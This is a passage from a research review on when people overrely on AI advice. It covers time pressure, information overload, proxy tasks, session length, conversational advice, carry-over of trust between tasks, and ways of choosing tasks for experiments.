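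Time pressure seems to make people rely more on AI advice when they see it from the start, in tasks as different as logic puzzles and tumour-cell estimates. This doesn't extend to tasks where people answer first and then have little time to revise. We also can't compare the size of the effect across these tasks, because an 18-point rise in overreliance and a 0.06 rise in a reliance score are changes in different measures.

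Findings about interventions are the riskiest to transfer. Suppose a hospital wants to reduce overreliance by making staff answer before they see the AI's advice. In the second alien experiment, this format lowered overreliance by 5 points without timers and by 15 points with them, compared with showing the advice first. If 80% of the hospital's decisions are hurried, the weighted average effect is 13 points, more than twice the effect without timers. These estimates are too imprecise for a real hospital to use, but they show how a pilot study without time pressure could lead it to reject a worthwhile change. With a different intervention, the error could go the other way. Such a pilot could overstate the benefit of explanations that take half a minute to read, since they can hardly help someone who has ten seconds.

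In the first alien experiment, the same comparison gives 14 points both with and without timers. Taken alone, this would suggest that the benefit of answering first doesn't depend on pressure. But if hurried habits persist, most of the measurements without timers came from people who were still behaving as if the timers were on. That would explain why 14 points is so close to the 15 points found under pressure in the second experiment.

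Persistence would also make it harder to predict results at work. A manager could measure the share of decisions that staff make under time pressure, but people who spend most of the day under pressure may decide just as quickly in the quiet hours. That share would then understate the influence of pressure, and how people usually work would matter more than the time they have for a particular case.

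Laboratory timers also don't fully reproduce time pressure at work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one. A person with a long queue can spend five seconds on an easy case and save the time for a hard one, but a ten-second limit per image prevents this. The alien puzzles allowed it, because people could ignore the recommended time for any one puzzle. They still averaged 41 seconds when the advice came first, well below the recommended 60. The stated limit was thus a poor guide to how much the timers hurried people, and researchers comparing a study with a workplace should measure how long decisions take in both.

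## Information overload, complexity and uncertainty

People can run out of time to check an AI's advice even without a deadline. A loan officer with a whole afternoon may be unable to work through a 300-page company file. This is information overload, which means having more relevant information than a person can process with the time and attention available. Researchers often call such tasks complex or difficult, but those words also cover problems that have little to do with the amount of information.

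The loan decision could be hard for four reasons. The file may contain many relevant facts. It may also contain many irrelevant ones that the officer has to read and discard. The facts may be few but hard to combine, for example if a large debt is alarming only when sales are falling. And even an officer who reads the file perfectly may not be able to tell whether the company will repay, because that depends on future events. Only the first two reasons concern overload in the strict sense. A shorter, better-organised file would help with both, but it would not remove the uncertainty about repayment. Where that uncertainty remains, even the best possible use of an AI's advice will produce some overreliance.

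### Deferring to the AI or missing its mistakes

Overload could increase overreliance in two ways. People may feel that the task is too much for them and leave the decision to the AI. Or they may keep deciding for themselves but overlook the AI's mistakes, because finding them takes too much work.

A longer file could lead people to follow more wrong advice because they defer to the AI more or because they miss more of its mistakes. Suppose people with a short file follow 70% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. If a longer file makes them defer, both figures should rise, perhaps to 85% and 60%. If it only makes them miss mistakes, the first figure should stay near 70% while the second rises. A study that reports only how often people agreed with the AI can't distinguish these two explanations. Overloaded people might also become confused and reject more right advice.

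Asking participants for their own answer before they see the advice also helps. Researchers can also point out the detail that should make participants suspicious. This should help people who missed the detail more than people who have stopped judging for themselves.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The model used either all eight facts or only the floor area and the number of bathrooms. It was also either a black box or "clear", meaning participants could see how much each fact added to the price.

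The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, participants stayed closer to this inflated price when they could see the model's numbers. The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout.

They tested this idea in the fourth experiment, with 800 people and two such apartments. Half the participants saw a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account. Without the message, people again stayed closer to the inflated prices when the model was clear. With the message, the clear and black-box groups did not differ significantly on either apartment.

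This fits the idea that people missed the mistakes, though not perfectly. The gap between the groups almost disappeared for one apartment, but for the other it shrank by only about 1.3 standard errors (a rough estimate from the published test statistics), so chance could explain that change. People may also have taken the message partly as an instruction to lower their estimates.

The results for ordinary apartments are evidence against deference. In the first two experiments, the people who saw the most information, those shown a clear model with eight features, strayed further from the model's predictions than the other groups did, and they would have been more accurate if they had followed it. This comparison was not planned in advance, but the difference appeared in both experiments.

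Salimzadeh (2024), in *Living in the Age of AI*, describes the apartment experiments as showing that people struggle to spot an AI's errors in tasks with more features. But the experiments always gave the same number of facts about each apartment, and the number that the model used had no strong effect on whether people corrected its mistakes. The experiments show that information about the model can make its mistakes harder to notice, but they did not test whether more information about the case has the same effect.

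The effect also depended on the procedure. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they learned there was a model. The clear model then made no detectable difference to how well they corrected its mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked at the apartments carefully.

### Learning when an AI fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did vary the number of features that people could see. Their participants played a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Accepting Marvin's verdict earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Participants could instead press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting its verdict pays on average only when

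4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* must be above 80%.

Participants could not judge the objects on their own, because the program chose the rule for defects at random. They could learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as small circles, only from feedback. Their scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased. One likely reason is that they had more patterns to consider. If every feature has two possible values, there are 12 possible patterns like "small and circular" with three features, and 40 with five.

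Extra features can therefore make an AI's weak spots harder to learn. However, these participants could not compare a recommendation with the facts in a file, as a loan officer can, so the experiment provides little evidence about how overload affects that kind of checking. Each condition also had only 25 workers, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter as probable spam, which may have removed the people whom the extra features confused most.

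Bansal and colleagues also made Marvin's errors less predictable. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted a pattern and never on others, the share of participants who chose the better action rose towards 100% with practice. When it was also wrong on 15% of the other objects, the share stayed close to 50%. Practice can't make random errors predictable. Lower average payoffs may also have contributed, because accepting Marvin's verdict on those other objects earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4.

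### When checking is easier than searching

A house search can be hard to complete but easy to check, like an anagram. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) asked 201 people to find the one house out of 12 that met either three or five requirements. With five requirements, a participant might have to look up to 60 details to find the right house, but only five to check the AI's suggestion. Among those who looked at the suggestion, on average 62% submitted it when it was right and 15% when it was wrong.

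That is a low rate of overreliance, as we would expect if people miss errors mainly when checking takes a lot of effort. The evidence is indirect, because Tolmeijer and colleagues did not vary how much effort checking took or report these rates separately for three and five requirements.

Participants in Tolmeijer and colleagues' study did significantly worse with five requirements in four of the six rounds, though Salimzadeh cites the study as finding that complexity had no significant effect on performance because participants learned the task. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest learning as the reason there was no significant difference in the other two rounds, which were the second rounds of the first and third sessions. But participants also did significantly worse with five requirements in the second round of the middle session, so learning can't be the whole explanation.

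### Planning a trip for now or in two weeks

Diagnostic tasks involve judging a current situation, while prognostic tasks involve predicting a future one. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) compared the two by having 258 people choose routes for trips. In the diagnostic version, the trip was happening now and participants saw exact values for features such as traffic and weather. In the prognostic version, the trip was two weeks away and they saw ranges and probabilities. The number of features was 4, 8 or 12. Everyone chose a route for three trips, both before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, which was wrong for one of the trips.

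When people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 18% of cases with 4 features, 26% with 8 and 34% with 12. They also switched more often in the prognostic version (31%) than in the diagnostic one (22%). Salimzadeh and colleagues conclude that complexity and uncertainty make people rely more on AI and make them worse at recognising bad advice. People's stated trust in the AI did not change.

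Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, gave a similar task to 128 pairs of people, who discussed the routes in a chat. The number of features was 4 or 8, and the information was either exact or uncertain. Uncertainty seemed to have the opposite effect here, because pairs agreed with the AI on 43% of trips when the information was uncertain and 65% when it was exact.

The two studies are easier to compare if we separate right advice from wrong advice. Neither publishes those rates directly, but we can narrow them down because the AI was right on exactly two trips out of three. Write *r* for the share of right advice that people followed, *o* for the share of wrong advice that they followed, and *c* for the share of correct final choices after wrong advice. Then

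accuracy = (2*r* + *c*)/3 and agreement = (2*r* + *o*)/3,

so *c* − *o* = 3 × (accuracy − agreement). As *c* and *o* can't add up to more than 100%, the published averages confine *r* and *o* to a range. The calculation assumes that "agreement" refers to final choices. The last two columns below show the results, which could be off by a point or two because of rounding.

| Condition | Accuracy | Agreement | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
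|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, 4 features | 79% | 62% | 81–93% | 0–25% |
| Individuals, 8 features | 58% | 54% | 59–81% | 0–44% |
| Individuals, 12 features | 61% | 55% | 62–83% | 0–41% |
| Individuals, diagnostic | 72% | 60% | 74–90% | 0–32% |
| Individuals, prognostic | 60% | 54% | 61–81% | 0–41% |
| Pairs, 4 features | 79% | 56% | 76–84% | 0–16% |
| Pairs, 8 features | 62% | 51% | 60–77% | 0–34% |
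| Pairs, exact information | 91% | 65% | 92–98% | 0–11% |
| Pairs, uncertain information | 51% | 43% | 46–65% | 0–38% |

Pairs with exact information rejected less than a tenth of the right advice, whereas pairs with uncertain information rejected at least a third. Uncertainty therefore increased underreliance, but it is unclear whether it also increased overreliance. If people were deferring to the AI, we would expect them to follow right advice more often, but none of the other comparisons clearly shows this. Pairs with uncertain information would have done better to defer, since they were right only 51% of the time and the AI was right 67%.

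On a harder task, people can switch to the AI's answer more often and still follow a smaller share of its correct advice, because more of them start out wrong. In the experiment with pairs, 87% of individual first answers were right with exact information, but only 45% were right with uncertain information. Many more people therefore needed to change their answers when the information was uncertain, and the advice often failed to persuade them.

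Even the increase in switching is hard to interpret. In the experiment with individuals, people who received wrong advice after a correct first answer kept that answer 50% of the time on average in the diagnostic version and 40% in the prognostic one, a measure called relative self-reliance. At those rates, wrong advice would have misled at least half of the people who had been right, yet Liu found that it hardly lowered accuracy in this experiment.

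The two results would be compatible if the published averages score people as zero when their first answer was already wrong. Relative self-reliance would then fall whenever the task got harder, even if the advice influenced no one. The switching rate could have a similar problem, because people who agreed with the AI from the start had no opportunity to switch.

The design also mixes several kinds of difficulty. Most of the features the researchers added to the longer versions could change over time, like the weather, so in the prognostic tasks more information also meant more uncertainty. Ranges and probabilities are also harder to combine than exact values. Each of the six conditions had its own four scenarios, so some of the differences may come from the particular trips. In the prognostic version, people were more accurate with 12 features than with 8. Salimzadeh and colleagues suggest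 that the hardest tasks led people to use the AI well, but the trips with 8 features may have been harder.

In a conference talk, Zhang and Yang (2026) described a cleaner way to separate sources of difficulty. They made a sorting task harder either by increasing the variation within each category or by making the categories more alike. Accurate advice made people considerably more efficient except when the variation within categories was low. Efficiency isn't the same as reliance, but the result suggests that difficult tasks shouldn't all be treated as equivalent.

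### Explanations as extra information

Explanations give people more to read, and many get longer as the number of facts in a case increases. For example, a list of how much each fact contributed to the AI's answer has four entries for a case with four facts and 12 for a case with 12.

Suppose that a person has one minute and needs four seconds to take in each item. Without an explanation, they can read 15 facts. If an explanation adds each fact's contribution to the AI's output, they can read only seven facts with their contributions. In a case with five facts, they have time to read everything, and the explanation may well help. In a case with 12, reading the explanation means skipping some of the facts, possibly including the one that would have revealed the AI's mistake. An explanation that people find useful in a task with few facts may therefore lead to worse decisions in one with many.

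The length of the extra information matters, and so does its use to the reader. The message about the unusual apartments also added to the screen, but it pointed people to the important fact so they didn't have to search for it.

In a survey reported in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020), 18 of 19 respondents said that more explanations gave them more information, but 15 of 21 saw a risk of cognitive load. These opinions do not show how the explanations affected decisions.

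Designers could let people request the extra information. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this in a task where participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs and could add a rating of how similar the faces were. When participants requested the ratings, they followed the AI's advice less and overrelied on it less than when the ratings were always on the screen. But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. When only 3 in 40 recommendations are wrong, a general reluctance to follow the AI can easily cause as many errors as it prevents. People may also have requested ratings mainly for the pairs they found hardest, in which case the difference in reliance is partly due to the difficulty of those pairs.

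### Many cues and little time

Overload depends on both the amount of information and the time available, so its effects may be hard to separate from those of time pressure. None of the experiments above varied both the number of cues and the time allowed. A simple experiment could do this by giving people 6 or 12 cues and 30 or 60 seconds, and reporting how often each of the four groups followed right and wrong advice.

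If only the time per cue matters, people with 12 cues and 60 seconds should behave like people with 6 cues and 30 seconds. But if they have to compare the cues with one another, twice the time would not be enough, because 6 cues form 15 possible pairs and 12 cues form 66. Comparing the two groups would help to separate the effect of the amount of information from the effect of the effort needed to combine it. It would also indicate whether a workplace can make up for longer files by allowing proportionally more time.

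*Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026), a trial now under way, varies both the difficulty of the task and whether the AI's advice is correct. Cao plans to recruit about 600 people in China and the United States, each of whom will complete eight reasoning and decision tasks. Seven come from kinds of task that everyone receives, and the eighth comes from one of three other kinds. If people rely more on the AI when tasks are harder, the gap in accuracy between tasks with correct advice and tasks with incorrect advice should widen as difficulty increases. Because the trial includes so many kinds of task, the data could also show whether this happens in most of them or only a few. The trial does not vary the time allowed. It is due to end in February 2027.

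## What the study format and earlier tasks add to measured reliance

How often people follow an AI's advice depends on how researchers run the session and what participants did before it, as well as on characteristics of the decision itself, such as the time allowed and the number of cues. Two studies of the same decision can therefore produce different results because their procedures differed or their participants had different past experiences with AI.

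### Predicting the AI instead of deciding

Some researchers evaluate AI explanations by giving participants a proxy task instead of the real decision. Often the task is to predict what the AI will answer. These researchers assume that people who can predict an AI's answers understand it and will therefore know when to follow it.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption with 24 photographs of meals. In the proxy task, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted whether the AI would put the fat content above a given threshold. In the actual task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw both a recommendation from the AI and an explanation. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 75% of the meals. Each explanation either showed four similar meals or listed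 the ingredients the AI had recognised, and participants saw each type for half of the photographs.

| | Proxy task, similar meals | Proxy task, ingredients | Actual task, similar meals | Actual task, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct answers when the AI made an error | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

Most people preferred and trusted similar meals in the proxy task but ingredients in the actual one. The last row matters more for reliance. Because the actual task had only two possible answers, this row shows that participants followed 37% of the wrong recommendations when they saw similar meals and 52% when they saw ingredients. The proxy results gave no reason to expect this 15-point difference. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

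Buçinca and colleagues attribute the contrast to mental effort. People can't predict the AI's answer without studying the explanation, but they can accept a recommendation without reading the explanation. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding, and the researchers suspect that participants in the actual task avoided the effort by following the AI.

A designer who relied on people's preferences in the proxy task would have chosen the similar meals, which also led to less overreliance, while preferences given after the actual task favored the ingredients. The proxy task would have led the designer to the better design, but only by luck, since its performance scores showed no difference.

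The two experiments differed in more than the question. Only the proxy task gave the true fat content, and participants earned $2 for about seven minutes of work on it, compared with $5 for about ten minutes on the other task. We therefore can't be sure that the effort of reading explanations caused the reversal. We can rule out the domain, though, because both experiments used the same photographs.

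Observing people's reasoning may change it. Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to do the actual task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Perhaps talking about the explanations made them pay more attention. However, these participants were mostly graduate students who came to a laboratory, while the others were online workers, so the difference could also come from who took part.

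### Fifty decisions in a row

Participants in reliance studies often make dozens of similar decisions in one sitting. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, list earlier experiments with 20 to 50 decisions per task and ask whether participants overrely partly because they get tired or bored.

In one study, 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI's prediction on the screen. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, and the AI was wrong exactly once in each block. Because the blocks came in random order, a change in behaviour over the series can't be due to later biographies being harder. Some participants did all ten blocks in one session, while others waited at least an hour between blocks.

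Overreliance rose over the series. In the single-session groups, the fitted rate went from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while the time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Such a rise would affect comparisons between studies of different lengths. If overreliance rises by 1.5 percentage points per block, the average over 50 decisions is about 4 points higher than the average over the first 20, even with the same task and people. Bansal and colleagues compared explanation styles on two tasks that differed in length, with 50 texts to judge for sentiment and 20 law-school questions. Wang and Yin avoided the problem by using 32 decisions in both tasks.

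The cause of the rise is less clear. If long sessions make people careless, short ones should help, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign that they did. In one of their analyses, people with short sessions overrelied significantly more. That analysis used group averages for each block, which ignored differences between individuals, and those differences matter a great deal with about a dozen people per group. When the researchers compared participants instead, they found no significant difference.

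The short sessions may not have been restful, since some participants complained about how many there were. People may also come to trust an AI more as they use it, regardless of how the sessions are arranged. Zhang and colleagues consider the question open.

To judge whether a finding transfers, it may be enough to know that the length of the series matters, even without knowing why. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI all day may behave more like a participant on the fiftieth biography, and a family doctor who consults one twice a week may behave more like a participant on the first. When researchers report overreliance block by block, as Zhang and colleagues did, readers can choose the more relevant figure.

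### Realistic tasks and typical participants

In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed the tasks in recent reliance studies and argued that the field largely neglects realistic decisions. Seven of the 22 studies in a related review by Raees and Papangelis used a simulated AI instead of a working one. About half of the 22 listed the use of laypeople or of tasks unrelated to participants' expertise as a limitation.

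Studies of trust and reliance may also use an unusual basic arrangement. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) points out that they typically assume the AI predicts exactly what the person has to decide. In hospitals, an AI may instead retrieve information or forecast possible outcomes. If an AI estimates that a patient has a 20% risk of a complication and the doctor must choose between two drugs, the doctor can't follow or reject the estimate, so the overreliance rate is undefined. Results from accept-or-reject studies then have no direct equivalent in the doctor's task, even if the studies closely match its domain.

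The type of participant is one unrealistic feature that may change the results. In their 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, gained significantly less from AI than other participants. Results from crowd workers might therefore underestimate the benefit to employees.

This difference may arise because crowd workers pay less attention, but they also tend to get different tasks. The standardised measure could also contribute, because the same gain in percentage points produces a smaller effect size if crowd workers vary more in ability than, say, the staff of one hospital.

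The finding is also about performance rather than reliance. Crowd workers could gain less because they ignore good advice or because they accept bad advice, and a designer would respond differently in each case. The meta-analysis excluded experiments in which researchers simulated the AI, so it doesn't cover a sizeable share of the reliance literature.

### A conversation or a one-line hint

Most of the experiments so far showed people a fixed recommendation, sometimes with an explanation, but many people now get advice by talking to an AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using the same questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts for both.

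Their third experiment had 420 student participants. Each first answered 30 two-option questions alone and then got advice on five of them. Half discussed each of the five with a language model for up to five minutes. The others saw a single message with the AI's answer and no reasons. On the first four questions, the AI was either always right or always wrong, and some participants learned the correct answer after each one. The fifth was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always recommended the wrong answer. The table shows how many people switched from their correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

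| First four answers from the AI | Learned the correct answers? | Conversation | One-line hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| All wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| All right | No | 38% | 19% |
| All wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

Overall, the AI persuaded 42% of people when they talked with it and 17% when it gave them a hint. A study that used only hints would have greatly underestimated how often a conversational assistant misleads people on these questions.

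The AI's record made a large difference, but only when people could find out what that record was. With feedback, the AI's earlier performance changed overreliance in conversation by 46 percentage points. Without feedback, people who had received four wrong answers were no harder to mislead than people who had received four right ones. (The 10-point difference in the other direction could easily be due to chance.)

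Reliance also depended on which questions were used. In an earlier experiment without feedback, Jones and colleagues used the question each participant was least confident about, and the AI persuaded about 90% of people, whatever its record. With the question they were most confident about, it persuaded fewer than half. The level of overreliance therefore didn't carry over even within the same pool of questions. With feedback, though, a good record increased persuasion for both kinds of question, so the direction of that effect was the same for both.

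### Beliefs that carry over to the next task

In these conversations, people judged an AI by its record on similar questions. Users of a general-purpose assistant have also used it for quite different tasks. Carry-over is the influence of an earlier task or condition on behaviour in a later one. Swaroop and colleagues suspected that hurried habits persisted in the alien puzzles, which would be carry-over within a single task.

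Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied carry-over between tasks. They had 240 adults in the United States use what appeared to be one AI system for three tasks in random order: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a one-day trip, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 30% of the sentences, 60% of the trips and 90% of the pictures.

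Each task had ten trials, for a total of 7,200. On every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then learned the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. They also gave an estimate before each task began.

When people's opinion of the AI was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, it tended to be 3 points higher at the start of the next, or 4 points in a simpler version of the analysis. Biswas and colleagues consider the tasks unrelated, so they take zero carryover as the rational benchmark. That seems too strict. An AI system that answers questions about pictures well is probably capable in general, so it makes sense to expect somewhat more from it in trip planning. The experiment therefore can't establish that people generalise too much, although it does show that they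 generalise.

Within each task, beliefs moved in the right direction but too slowly. The benchmark here is Bayes' rule, which describes how far evidence should shift a belief. After the *t*-th answer in a task, it gives

new belief = old belief + (outcome − old belief)/(*n* + *t*),

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The number *n* expresses how firmly the person held the starting belief, as if it came from *n* earlier answers. Participants' actual changes were about half as large as the rule prescribes (0.52 in the main analysis, and 0.47 to 0.49 in the others).

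Suppose one person has just finished the picture questions and believes the AI is right 85% of the time, while another has just finished the grammar task and believes it is right 45% of the time. If 30% of this 40-point gap carries over to trip planning, they might start that task with beliefs of 72% and 60%. Both hold their starting belief as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier answers, and both then see the AI get six out of ten trips right. By Bayes' rule, the first person should end at (7.2 + 6)/20 = 66% and the second should stay at 60%, so the gap shrinks from 12 points to 6. If the first person moves only half as far, they end at 69% and the gap shrinks only to 9.

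The figure of one half is uncertain. To estimate *n*, Biswas and colleagues asked people what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Many replies failed the strictest consistency checks, and the main analysis could use only 3,430 changes in belief. Random error in such replies makes the benchmark less accurate, which tends to make people look less responsive to evidence than they are.

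### How much of the carry-over is real?

A more serious problem with the 3-to-4-point figure is that some people are generally optimistic about AI, and they will give high estimates at the end of one task and at the start of the next even if the first task taught them nothing. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points per 10 and was no longer statistically significant.

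But that estimate is probably too low. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high belief will tend to finish it with a high belief too. Their starting belief then has less room to rise between the second task and the third, so a high final belief goes with a smaller rise, which lowers the estimate even if carry-over exists.

The random order of the tasks provides better evidence, because chance decided whether a person had just used the AI at its best or at its worst. Each additional percentage point of actual accuracy in the previous task raised the next starting belief by 0.088 points. Moving from the grammar task's 30% to the picture task's 90% would raise it by about 5 points (95% interval roughly 3 to 8). General optimism can't explain this effect. However, the AI was always bad at grammar and always good at pictures, so the experiment can't separate the effect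 of its accuracy from that of the task itself.

The effect on behaviour looks modest. People let the AI answer more often when they believed it was more accurate. Based on the strength of that association, someone who otherwise delegates half of their decisions would delegate about 2 more in 100 if they believed the AI was 5 points more accurate. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI's record on similar questions had an effect of 46 points. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that experience with the same kind of task matters much more than experience with a different kind.

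*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) also provides evidence that people distinguish between tasks when deciding how much to trust an AI. In its experiment, an AI gave confident wrong answers to either mathematics or trivia questions, and people's trust then differed between the two types.

### From one system to another

Bad experiences with one system may also affect how people treat systems they have never used. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) reports a survey-based experiment in which algorithms helped people with several tasks. As Biswas and colleagues summarise it, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to human-AI collective efficacy, roughly people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. Willingness to use a system is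 an attitude, though, and people may still follow the system's advice when they see it.

People seem to generalise more readily about AI systems than about other people. Longoni and colleagues found that an AI's failure affected opinions of other AI systems more than one person's failure affected opinions of other people. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found the same asymmetry in moral judgement. Participants' distrust of an AI that behaved harmfully spread to AI systems in general more than their distrust of a person who behaved harmfully spread to people in general.

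If this also holds for reliance, study participants bring opinions from every AI system they have used or heard about, and researchers can't remove this influence by giving the study's AI a new name.

### What a single-task study leaves out

An employee might use one assistant to draft emails in the morning, fix a spreadsheet at noon and check a contract in the afternoon. A single-task study of contract checking would measure how people respond to the assistant without having done the earlier tasks with it. Participants would still have some past experience with AI, but the researchers would not control it and usually would not record it.

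This makes results harder to transfer in two ways. The employee may rely on the AI more or less than the participants did because the employee's expectations are higher or lower. The effect of an intervention may also depend on those expectations. For example, a warning that the AI makes mistakes may strongly affect someone who has seen it succeed all morning but barely affect someone who has already stopped trusting it. No experiment described here tests this directly. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversation increased overreliance by 15 to 42 percentage points compared with a hint, depending on the AI's record and whether people knew that record. But with only 39 to 61 people in each group, much of that variation could be due to chance.

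Researchers can also mistake differences in people's history with AI for differences between tasks. Suppose one lab studies contracts with people who use AI every day, and another studies X-rays with people who rarely do. If the first group relies more on the AI, the researchers may conclude that contracts encourage reliance. Even a person's general attitude makes a measurable difference before they see the AI do anything. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation started each task with a belief about 8 points higher.

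### The multi-task experiment is artificial too

The evidence for carry-over between tasks comes from an experiment whose format is far from everyday use. Participants had to choose between answering themselves and letting the AI answer, and they saw the AI's answer only in the feedback, so they could base their choice only on their general opinion of the AI and of themselves. People who can read a suggested itinerary before accepting it may notice that it schedules a museum visit on a day the museum is closed, regardless of how well they thought the AI handled grammar. The format may therefore exaggerate how much beliefs from earlier tasks influence reliance.

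Biswas and colleagues defend the simple choice because people often accept or reject an AI's suggestion in a single step, as when a code editor offers to complete a line. But a programmer sees the suggested line before accepting it. They also note that the comparison with Bayes' rule required them to identify each piece of evidence and each decision to rely on the AI, which would be hard to do in a conversation.

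With a live model instead of scripted answers, different people would have seen different mistakes, and the study could not have held the AI's accuracy on each task constant. However, because the scripted errors came at random points, people could learn how often the AI failed on a task but had little chance to learn when it would fail. The grammar task was also unusual because the AI got only 30% of the yes-or-no questions right, which is worse than chance. Few people will have used an assistant that inaccurate. Carry-over may be weaker when an assistant's accuracy varies less from task to task.

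Immediate feedback is probably the most important difference. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study learned the correct answer after every trial, and Jones and colleagues found that an AI's record affected reliance only when people had such feedback. A programmer soon finds out whether code runs, but someone who asks for career advice may never know whether it was good. If users judge an assistant mainly by tasks where its mistakes are easy to see, someone who has used it successfully for programming may bring that confidence to medical questions, where errors are much harder to notice. Neither experiment tested this, because Biswas and colleagues gave feedback on all three tasks and Jones and colleagues used only one kind of task.

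## Choosing which tasks to study

Researchers who want a result to hold beyond one task have to choose which other tasks to study. That choice limits what they can conclude, however many people they recruit.

Evidence is mixed on whether people overrely less on AI advice when they see it only after giving a first answer. In the second alien-puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, overreliance was lower in this format than when the advice came first, and the difference was larger with timers than without. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of radiology, participants who had to record a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports no reduction in overreliance when the advice came after a first answer and explained why that answer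 was worse than the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three measures intended to stop people from automatically accepting advice did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

These experiments used different tasks, participants and explanations, so we can't tell which difference made their results disagree. Researchers planning a new study could choose their tasks in at least five ways.

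| Way of choosing | Tasks for the question about answering first | What the results could support |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Fake hotel reviews or defendants' profiles from public datasets | A claim about those tasks |
| Deliberate contrast | Looking for a clause in a contract, with searchable or unsearchable text and one minute or ten | A claim that ease of checking or time changes the effect in such tasks |
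| Representative sampling | A random selection of the scans that one hospital's radiologists judged with AI advice last year | An average effect for that hospital's work |
| Systematic sampling of a design space | Dozens of versions of a diagnosis puzzle, with different numbers of symptoms, time limits, payments and AI accuracy | A predicted effect for any combination of these features |
| Search for failures | Tasks on which people can only guess, or on which people and the AI tend to make the same mistake | A claim about where the current theory fails |

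### Convenience

Researchers often choose tasks such as detecting fake hotel reviews because they are easy to run. Raees and Papangelis warn that studies with online crowd workers capture only a general notion of human-AI decision-making, and call for tasks that properly represent the decisions under study.

A single setting can be enough to show that an effect exists. Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, even though they want behavioural scientists to choose experiments differently. They cite field experiments in which job applicants with characteristically Black names got fewer interviews than those with white names. But the alien puzzles have already provided evidence that answering first can reduce overreliance. Testing this on hotel reviews would show whether it works there too, but readers would still have to guess about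 contracts and X-rays.

### Deliberate contrast

If researchers suspect that a task characteristic matters, they can choose tasks that differ in it. Answering before seeing the AI's advice might help most when people are in a hurry, as results from the alien puzzles suggest, or when they can't easily check the advice. Researchers could use the contract task in the table to test both ideas without changing the contracts or the question. Repeating it with patient files would show whether the pattern holds in a second domain.

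*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used deliberate contrast to study which AI advisors people are willing to use. Its 121 participants first read how three AI advisors responded to eight everyday dilemmas. One advisor matched the participant's values in both its decisions and its reasons, another only in its decisions, and the third only in its reasons. Participants then said, for each of six new tasks, which advisor, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would allow to act for them.

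The researchers varied the tasks by whether the outcome bears on the user's identity and whether it affects other people. Earlier work had linked both to people's willingness to delegate. Three tasks involved personal communication (a conflict with someone close, a provocative public comment and an apology). The other three were allocating a charity donation, screening job candidates and moderating online content.

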